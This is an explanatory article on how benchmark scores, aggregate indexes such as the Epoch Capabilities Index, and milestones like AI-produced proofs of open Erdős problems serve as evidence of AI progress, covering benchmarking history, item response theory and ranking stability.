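# Benchmark scores and milestones as evidence of AI progress

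## The two kinds of evidence and the claims they are used for

Arguments about how far and how fast artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced rest mostly on two kinds of evidence, benchmark scores and milestones. To produce benchmark scores, researchers give many AI systems the same tasks, mark the answers by the same rule and compare the results. Milestones are single achievements that people treat as signs of progress. For example, OpenAI's model GPT-4 passed the US bar exam in 2023, and Google's system won a gold medal in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Milestones are rarer than scores, which number in the thousands, but newspapers report them, while few people outside the field read the scores. People use both to support claims of very different strength, often without noticing that they have moved from one claim to another.

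### Benchmarks, indexes, milestones and anecdotes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts: a problem that specifies what the system must predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The system must identify each digit, and its score is the share it gets right. Benchmarks for language models are more like school tests. MMLU consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and technology executives cite its results to shareholders.

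An aggregate index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines an AI system's scores on many benchmarks into a single number.

A milestone is a single achievement that people treat as a sign of progress, like an exam pass, a medal or a proof. An anecdote is a report of a single success or failure whose author does not say how many attempts there were or how the case was chosen. Enthusiasts and sceptics both have plenty of anecdotes, such as a programmer's post about an AI model that built a working app overnight, or a screenshot of a chatbot miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

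A milestone is not always an anecdote, because "milestone" describes what people make of an achievement and "anecdote" describes how somebody reported it. Google's Olympiad medal, for example, is a milestone but not an anecdote. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research institute Epoch AI, points out that the judges received Google's solutions anonymously and through the same process as the students' work. Two judges marked each solution against a detailed rubric and argued over the marks. Google picked neither the problems nor the judges, and the number of problems is public. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defines an AI competition by similar features: an objective ranking of entries, a time limit, and independent teams that make their attempts in parallel.

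The programmer's post, by comparison, lacks a denominator, the number of tasks or attempts that produced the reported successes. The model may have succeeded on the first try or the fortieth, and ten other programmers may have tried the same thing, failed and posted nothing. When people announce successes but not failures, the public record makes the systems look better than they are, which is known as reporting bias. Published rules only partly prevent this. They fix the number of problems in the contest, but a company whose system did badly may never disclose that it tried.

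Some cases fall between the two kinds. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had AI agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Outsiders could inspect the compiler, so the success was more than hearsay. But the experiment was a single run, and Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, did not know the criteria for stopping it. He had the impression that Carlini decided largely on gut feeling.

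### How researchers came to rely on benchmarks

For its first thirty years, AI research relied largely on demonstrations to show progress. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered grants from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that required no deliverables, and "toy" programs that impressed people because no machine had done the same before. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe DARPA managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work and instead watched the speakers for signs of nerves. A few small demonstrations could also lead to large predictions in the press. Under the headline "Human Brains Replaced?", *Science* suggested that the perceptron, an early neural network, might one day make decisions and translate languages.

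One early exception came around 1960, when two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then tested other people's methods on this shared set. In the most striking result, described in *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy got 19.6%. Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, but warned that it was an incomplete standard. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of that method, later trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which is probably the first recorded case of a split between training and test data.

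Benchmarking took hold only when funding ran short. By the mid-1980s, companies had sold "expert systems", programs made of hand-written if-then rules, for jobs far beyond their abilities, and funders had lost patience. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, proposed funding speech recognition through a contest. Teams would use their systems to transcribe recordings that were new to those systems, the team with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first round in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and a statistical system from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed statistical systems as "dumb engineering". According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical system won narrowly that year and decisively the next, with five more teams competing.

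According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the 1987 result helped bring on the "AI winter", the long slump in funding and interest. Koch and Peterson say the slump came first and the contest followed as a way to decide what still deserved funding. Their order looks right, because Sears made the proposal in 1985, and Orr and Kang also treat the contests as a way to restore trust that the field had already lost.

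Researchers complained that being tested was like being back in first grade, but some labs joined the tests without DARPA funding, and researchers began scoring their own systems every hour. In 2010, Mark Liberman wrote in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, that the competitive evaluation of algorithms was the standard way of doing research across a wide range of fields.

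ImageNet is a benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In the 2012 contest, a neural network that became known as AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15.3%, meaning that the right label was not among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error of 26.2% for the runner-up. The contestants did not have the test labels, and the test set, at about 150,000 images, was too large for luck to explain a gap of eleven points. According to Koch and Peterson, the design closely resembled a network from 1989, made far larger with the help of graphics chips. But the score settled an argument that theory had not, and from 2013 research on neural networks grew rapidly while work on rival methods stagnated. Koch and Peterson count that as a loss as well as a gain, since a field that rewards only accuracy has little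 reason to explore methods that are easier to explain or cheaper to run.

### Four claims, and what each would need

AlexNet's result showed that one system was better than another at one task. People have since drawn much more from results like it, and from milestones too. Four claims in particular tend to run together:

- **existence**: an AI can do this at least once;
- **comparison**: system A is better than system B;
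- **reliability**: an AI does this kind of task reliably;
- **speed**: progress is getting faster.

The existence claim is the easiest to establish. A single success is enough, provided that somebody has checked it and that the AI did the work. The number of attempts hardly matters, because a correct proof found on the thousandth attempt is still correct. Even a hundred failures cannot refute the claim. The miscounted "strawberry" shows that a chatbot sometimes gets the count wrong, but leaves open whether it can get it right. An existence claim can be undermined by undisclosed human help or by contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their solutions in an AI's training material, because a model that recites a stored answer has not solved the problem. Orr and Kang mention that a dataset commonly used to train language models turned out to contain test examples from GLUE,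 a well-known language benchmark. To guard against contamination, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* proposes a strict rule: treat test data as leaked from the moment anyone puts it online or sends it to a model.

To be compared, two systems have to face the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same marking. The DARPA speech tests show that this was hard to arrange. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, Pallett's official description of the June 1988 round, also covers the earlier rounds. In March 1987 BBN reported results on 100 recorded sentences from four speakers, for a system trained on the voices of the people it would hear. About a month later CMU reported results on 100 different sentences from ten speakers, for a system meant to cope with any voice. Marking was also a problem. The answer key had "San-Diego"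 as one word and BBN's system produced two, while CMU's output contained items such as "CITRUS-1", a label for one way of pronouncing "citrus". For the October round the organisers distributed shared scoring software, but they also deliberately reused some sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March, which pushed the scores down. The two types of system first got an identical test set in June 1988, with 300 sentences from 12 speakers. Eight of those speakers were also in the pool from which teams drew their training data, so the researchers agreed on a standard training set that left them out. On recorded speech, the narrow win of 1987 is therefore weak evidence that the statistical approach was better, and the 1988 round was a much fairer test.

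Language models have brought the problem back in another form, since companies train them on huge amounts of web text and outsiders cannot tell how much of that training prepared each model for a given test. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed harder. The remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that benchmarks generally rank models in contradictory ways, but that the rankings largely agree after this extra training.

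Comparing systems requires only their ranking, not their absolute scores. This matters because rankings carry over to other datasets better than scores do. Hardt describes a dataset called ImageNot, which researchers filled with noisy web images and made as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. But when a benchmark merges many different tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models to the list can change the order at the top.

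Reliability is a claim about levels, so it needs the figure that travels badly. It also needs a denominator. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ tasks $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The measured error of a system $f$ is then its average loss:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

A user wants to know the expected error, which is the average error over all the tasks of this sort that might come up. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the measured error can be used to estimate it. The test data must be independent of the system, which contamination violates. The tasks must be independent draws from the population the user cares about, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is stricter than people expect. A system with a true success rate of 74% will get all of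 ten tasks right about one time in twenty, whereas a perfect score on 300 tasks would make any rate much below 99% hard to believe.

Even then the claim covers only tasks like those in the test. A claim about a broader ability, such as understanding language or doing science, also requires construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with further assumptions $A$, which need evidence of their own. One example is GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote to be hard even for people with web access. Burnham takes a high score on it to mean that a model can answer self-contained graduate-level science questions, but not as a direct measure of how much the model would help a working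 scientist. His Epoch AI colleague Adamczewski agrees but objects that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar enough.

The speed claim needs the strongest evidence. Two measurements at different dates give a rate of progress, but telling whether the rate has changed takes at least three. They must all be on one scale, and a step on that scale has to mean the same near the bottom as near the top. Benchmarks have trouble meeting these requirements because they saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. The best methods now get about 99.87% on MNIST, so a far better system could add almost nothing to the score. GPQA took about two years to saturate, by Burnham's estimate, while many benchmarks now last only months. Researchers then move to a harder test, and the old series of scores breaks off. Aggregate indexes are an attempt to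 repair the broken series by linking old and new benchmarks through the systems that took both. Milestones have dates but no common unit for measuring, for example, the distance between an exam pass and a new proof.

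## The case for aggregate benchmark scores

One reason to rely on benchmark scores is that they count failures, which companies can leave out when they announce a milestone. The tester fixes the list of tasks beforehand, and the tasks a model fails stay in the total. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs a benchmark called GDP.pdf with 100 tasks about long professional documents. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model attempts each task five times, so every score is a share of 500 attempts at the same tasks. In another of its tests, models carry out chores in office software. A task scores zero if it ends in an error, or if the model does something it had to avoid, even if it gets everything else right.

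The tester also sets the conditions. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts, and on most of its tests a model gets no credit for a second try. Anyone who doubts a score can look up how the model was tested and who graded it, and can rerun the test if the tasks are public. Scores also have a common unit, which milestones lack, so 60% and 70% on the same 500 attempts are easy to compare.

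A single benchmark eventually saturates, so it can't support comparisons over many years. Epoch AI built its index to avoid this problem and has published the method and code.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A mark depends on the paper as well as the student, so 60% on a hard paper may reflect more ability than 80% on an easy one. The theory estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the papers together, from the marks alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does the same for AI models and benchmarks, with one equation:

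$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its index value, and $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The slope $\alpha$ sets how steep that curve is.

A hypothetical benchmark with $D = 150$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ shows how saturation appears in the equation, with scores hardly moving as models keep improving. A model with a capability of 150 has an expected score of 50%, since $C - D$ is zero. At 164, $\alpha(C - D)$ is 1.4 and the expected score is 80%. At 174, $\alpha(C - D)$ is 2.4 and the expected score is 92%. Another ten points of capability, up to 184, would add only five percentage points.

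Benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 better, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

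The scores determine $D$ and $\alpha$, as long as enough models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose that an old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.1. An early model took only the old test, a late model took only the new one, and both scored 50%. Those two results alone don't show which model is better. But a third model took both tests, and scored 80% on the old one and 20% on the new one. By the equation, its capability is 14 points above the old test's difficulty and 14 points below the new test's, so the new test is 28 points harder. The late model is therefore 28 points more capable than the early one, although they never took the same test.

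An Epoch AI table of results on three mathematics benchmarks shows how two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third model. Meta's LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, scored 11% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and has no score on the other two benchmarks. GPT-5, from August 2025, has no GSM8K score, but it scored 87% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school contest, and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-4o mini connects them, with 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock AIME. That link is weak by itself because both scores lie where the curve relating capability to score is nearly flat, so a small error in the score means a large error in estimated capability. The index needs many such links, and benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, to place models reliably on one scale.

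*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairings. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks, and Google DeepMind funded the paper. DeepMind's models appear in the ranking, though Epoch AI holds full rights over the index. A model gets a value only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative.

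Scores like these determine the relative distances between models, but someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit. If Epoch AI added 50 to every capability and every difficulty, each $C - D$ would stay the same, and so would each expected score. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI set the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130, and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting at 150. One index point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. A score of 160 means only that a model is above GPT-5 by half that distance.

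Scores are also noisy, and a model with only a few of them could fit at several places on the scale. Epoch AI therefore estimates everything together using Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values rather than a single estimate. It publishes each model's average and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the equation and its other assumptions hold. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

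Each benchmark has its own amount of noise in the fit. If $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores where the expected score is 50%, then at an expected score of $\mu$ the standard deviation is

$$2s\sqrt{\mu(1 - \mu)}$$

If the invented benchmark has an $s$ of 0.1, the typical error is 10 percentage points for a model that should score 50%, about 5 for one that should score 92%, and 2 for one that should score 99%. The errors shrink as scores rise, but the curve flattens faster, so the same errors come to roughly 4, 7 and 20 index points. The last of these is the whole distance between the anchor models. A saturated benchmark thus loses its influence on the top of the ranking even if nobody removes it. Few models do well on very new benchmarks yet, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the estimates of these benchmarks' difficulty come out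 somewhat too high.

Epoch AI uses only scores in the fit. It leaves out release dates, computing power and company names, so newer models can rank higher only by scoring better.

One number per model describes benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores and found an average $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain, of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They also used their capability estimates to predict models' "time horizons", which had played no part in the fit. A time horizon, as estimated by the research organisation METR, is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between the two measures on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85, against a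 median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. This is good evidence that an aggregate carries more information than a typical benchmark, though time horizons also come from fixed sets of tasks and don't establish how well models perform in real work.

The prediction errors also follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths, which a single score cannot show.

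### Why rankings last better than levels

Since every slope in the equation is positive, a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Apart from noise, models should therefore rank in the same order on every benchmark, even if their scores differ widely from one benchmark to another. Researchers in image recognition have tested this very thoroughly.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and crowd workers picked the ones that showed the right object from grids of 48 candidates. Every existing model they tested did worse on 10,000 of the new images than on the original ones. The best model's accuracy, the share of images it labelled correctly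 on its first guess, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The drops ranged from 11 to 14 points, equal to about five years of progress in the field, and chance could explain one or two points at most.

The order hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both sets of images, and a well-known later network, ResNet-152, was 21st on both. The old leader slipped to third, but the new leader also scored 72.2%. A straight line summarises the results for all the models:

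$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Because 1.11 is greater than 1, the better models' scores fell less. If years of tuning against the old test images had merely inflated the scores, the later models' scores should have fallen the most.

Recht and colleagues traced most of the drop to the choice of images. They built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying how often the crowd workers had picked the images. Accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet when an average of 93% of workers had picked each image, and 12 points lower when the average was 73%. That 14-point difference is about as large as the full range of accuracies among the networks that came after AlexNet. So a statement such as "this model recognises 80% of objects" depends heavily on how the test's creators chose the photographs, which few people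 who repeat the figure will know.

They also offer a simple model of why the order survives. Suppose that each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each AI model has a skill $k$, and the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(k - \tau)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, a right answer amounts to the sum of two normal variables staying below $k$, and the accuracy works out as

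$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{k - m}{\sqrt{1 + v}}\right)$$

This is nearly the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with $k$ in place of $C$, $m$ in place of $D$ and $1/\sqrt{1+v}$ in place of $\alpha$. The slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty, and a test with widely varying tasks has a shallow curve. Harder images raise $m$ and lower every model's score, but they cannot reorder the models, because only $k$ differs between models. Recht and colleagues warn against treating this as the true explanation. If models had several separate skills, a new selection of images could favour some skills over others and change the order.

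Repeating a procedure shows only that rankings hold under small changes. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested large changes in *ImageNot*, using a dataset of the same name that was designed to differ from ImageNet. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, and human annotators checked its labels. ImageNot has unrelated categories such as "cleats" and "batter", and software chose its images from a web crawl based on their captions, so many of the labels are wrong. A neural network correctly identified which dataset an image came from 97% of the time.

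Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to the much later vision transformers. They knew what order to expect and could have kept tuning a design until it ranked where they expected, so they fixed the number of tuning runs in advance and gave every design the same budget. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, out of 362,880 possible orders. Their accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, against 57% to 85% on ImageNet. To compare relative gains, Salaudeen and Hardt divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's, and the results on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

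The perfect match slightly overstates how well rankings carry over. Most of the nine designs were notable advances in their time, and large advances are easier to rank than close rivals. When the researchers blurred, cropped and otherwise altered the test images, the top two designs changed places, though they did so on both datasets. Earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, which the paper discusses, found that rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older datasets. The researchers also retrained each design on the new images. A finished model used in unfamiliar conditions is not retrained, and standard ImageNet models lost 40 to 45 points on photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

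Model rankings also stay fairly stable when the scoring method changes. About 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, so which label counts as correct is partly a convention. But Freiesleben and Zezulka find that models rank in largely the same order whether scoring counts only the first guess, accepts any of five guesses, or allows several correct labels.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, a benchmark with bad labels and odd categories can still do its job of showing researchers which of two designs to keep. The argument strongly supports comparison claims but offers little support for reliability claims, and Salaudeen and Hardt caution that their finding may not hold when benchmarks are used to measure what a model can do.

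### Whether this holds for language models

For language models the evidence is weaker, partly because outsiders cannot tell how well each model's training prepared it for a given test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* has the most direct measurements, from 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the models as released, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which model was better for about three-quarters of model pairs, compared with the half expected by chance. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks on the same subject, at 0.54 for language understanding and 0.55 for mathematics. Random error can't explain all of the disagreement, because considerable disagreement remains when only statistically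 significant differences are counted.

After every model received the same extra training for each benchmark, the average τ rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put nearly nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that had been an outlier, saw its average τ with the other benchmarks rise from 0.23 to 0.74. A single underlying factor then accounted for 86% of the variation in the scores, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from unequal preparation.

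This supports an index less than it may seem to, because the 86% describes models after extra training, whereas Epoch AI uses the scores of models as they are. The higher agreement is relevant to somebody who wants to adapt a model to a particular job, but the 0.52 is closer to the situation of somebody who uses a model as it comes. The experiment also used mostly multiple-choice tests and only models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

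*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to prepare all the models equally, without the training examples that the earlier method needed. GSM8K and MathQA, which both test mathematics, ranked the models differently before this preparation but largely agreed afterwards. GSM8K and a close variant, GSM-plus-mini, agreed from the start. Language-model rankings therefore seem to hold when the questions change, as image-model rankings did for Recht and colleagues, but they are less reliable when the type of test changes.

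Pooling dozens of benchmarks should reduce the effect of uneven preparation, since a model that is over-prepared for one test may be under-prepared for another. Pooling won't help if a company prepares its model for all the popular tests at once. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, prepare this way more aggressively than other developers.

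### What depends on the choice of tests

Pooling scores across tasks also has drawbacks. Hardt, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares a benchmark made of many tasks to an election in which each task votes on how to rank the models. Every voting rule has flaws, and the more varied the tasks are, the more the ranking can depend on irrelevant changes. Somebody also has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one.

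Artificial Analysis makes these decisions openly. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results, $\sum_b w_b \times \text{score}_b$, where the company chooses the weights $w_b$. The version in use since November 2026 has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the index.

| Category | Test | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: long business projects | 91 | 15% |
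| | AutomationBench-AA: chores in office software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: work at a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific work at the command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2: hard physics problems | 40 | 10% |
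| General | AA-Omniscience: factual questions, with credit for not making things up | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond: difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning | 1,000 | 10% |

The main advantage of the Artificial Analysis index over Epoch AI's is that it tests models under uniform conditions. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself but takes many scores from other sources, which often use different scaffolds (software that gives a model tools, repeated attempts or self-checking). Some of these scores come from the models' developers, who may publish only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones. Bad results therefore count fully in the Artificial Analysis index but somewhat less in Epoch AI's.

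However, plain averages are not directly comparable when the tests change. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index may differ because the tests changed as well as the models, and stores them separately. On 2 November, soon after the release of version 5.0, only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a total score for that version. Epoch AI can keep old models on its scale without retesting them, although their scores may shift slightly as it adds new results to the fit.

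The Artificial Analysis index went through nine versions between January and November 2026. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the January revision as a shift from saturated knowledge tests to harder tests of business work. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped another saturated test, upgraded three and gave more weight to tasks that take many steps. It has since removed five of the June version's nine tests, including the most heavily weighted one, and replaced most of the others with newer or harder editions.

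The June revision shows how much such decisions matter. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a third-party copy of the leaderboard, records the scores from nine days earlier.

| Model | 7 June | 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed in the same order, with the same gap between them. But the gap between Gemini and Claude grew from about 4 points to 10, and MiniMax lost its 3-point lead over DeepSeek. The models had presumably not changed in those nine days. By contrast, when Artificial Analysis (2026) kept the same tests in August and mainly upgraded the AI models that grade answers, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed "largely consistent". As with ImageNet, the details of marking affected the scores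 more than the rankings, but a different mix of tasks could change the models' relative positions too.

A model that beats another on every test has the higher aggregate score under any set of positive weights, but if each model is better on some tests, their ranking may depend on the weights. Suppose one model scores 80 in coding and 40 in science, and its rival scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, the first model leads by 60 to 57.5. With 40% for coding and 60% for science, the rival leads by 59 to 56. Real models' scores can be just as uneven. In Raschka's gallery, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

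The most heavily weighted tests also require a choice of judge. On AA-Briefcase, AI models compare pairs of finished projects, and Artificial Analysis combines their verdicts with pass-or-fail checks into an Elo rating, like those used in chess. To include the rating in its average, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a fixed rating of 1,000, so it contributes 0.25, but this doesn't mean it completed a quarter of the work. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1.

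The fit determines how much each result counts, but Epoch AI still chooses the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. Any general collection puts specialised models at a disadvantage, so Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI explains that a model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 does mathematics as well as one would expect of a model at 160, but does less well on the other benchmarks.

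## The case for milestones

Most benchmarks come with an answer key, so they can contain only problems that somebody has already solved, and a model can at best match the people who wrote the test. Open problems don't have this limit. The case for milestones rests mainly on results like those of 2026, when AI models helped to settle several famous open questions in mathematics.

### What one success can prove

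A single genuine success refutes the claim that AI can't do original mathematics, however many failures came first. Suppose that a system has the same probability $p$ of solving a problem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If the system can't solve the problem at all, $p$ is 0, and no number of attempts will produce a success. A verified success therefore proves that the system can solve the problem, even if the company didn't report its failures. But $p$ may still be tiny. If $p$ is 1%, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, so a company can be almost sure of having a success to announce even though its system fails 99 times out of 100. The announcement would be no evidence that the system usually solves the problem.

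A failure proves much less than a success. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and had found only a lesser new result. About three months later, a mathematician working with Claude released a proof, so the earlier failure had not shown that the problem was beyond AI.

Open problems also guard against contamination, because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. They come from a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of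 a proof, so the researchers need no answer key.

Sometimes a problem is listed as open only because people have forgotten the solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős problem #333 on Christmas morning 2025. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In January a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to go through 700 problems marked as open, and reported new solutions to four and forgotten old solutions to nine. A famous problem is much less likely to have a forgotten solution, since specialists would probably know if somebody had solved it.

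A proof is also worth having for its own sake. A high score on GPQA or a similar test suggests that a model can help scientists, but that inference may be wrong. A model that answers a question mathematicians were trying to answer has already done a piece of research, so less inference is needed. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who found one such result "exciting in itself" and not just a sign of what might come. An Olympiad gold medal lacks this value because the problem setters already have the solutions.

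Adamczewski and Bloom also measured the gap between what a model can do and what it usually does. With one attempt per conjecture and a fixed budget, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and four other models settled none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied settings, and it settled three more. It disproved conjecture #74 in all six attempts and proved #126 in all four, but it succeeded in only two of four attempts at #1 and one of three at each of #548 and #571. It also failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures.

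If OpenAI had announced only the five solutions, readers could not have known that the model solves #74 every time and #548 occasionally. Even six successes in six attempts are too few to establish reliability.

### Four results from 2026

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) quotes a reference book that calls this "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry". Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points, as $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. According to Smithsonian Magazine, most mathematicians assumed he was right.

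On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. For some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs one unit apart. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, such a set of ten billion points would have at least 100 billion of these pairs. The model's construction used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

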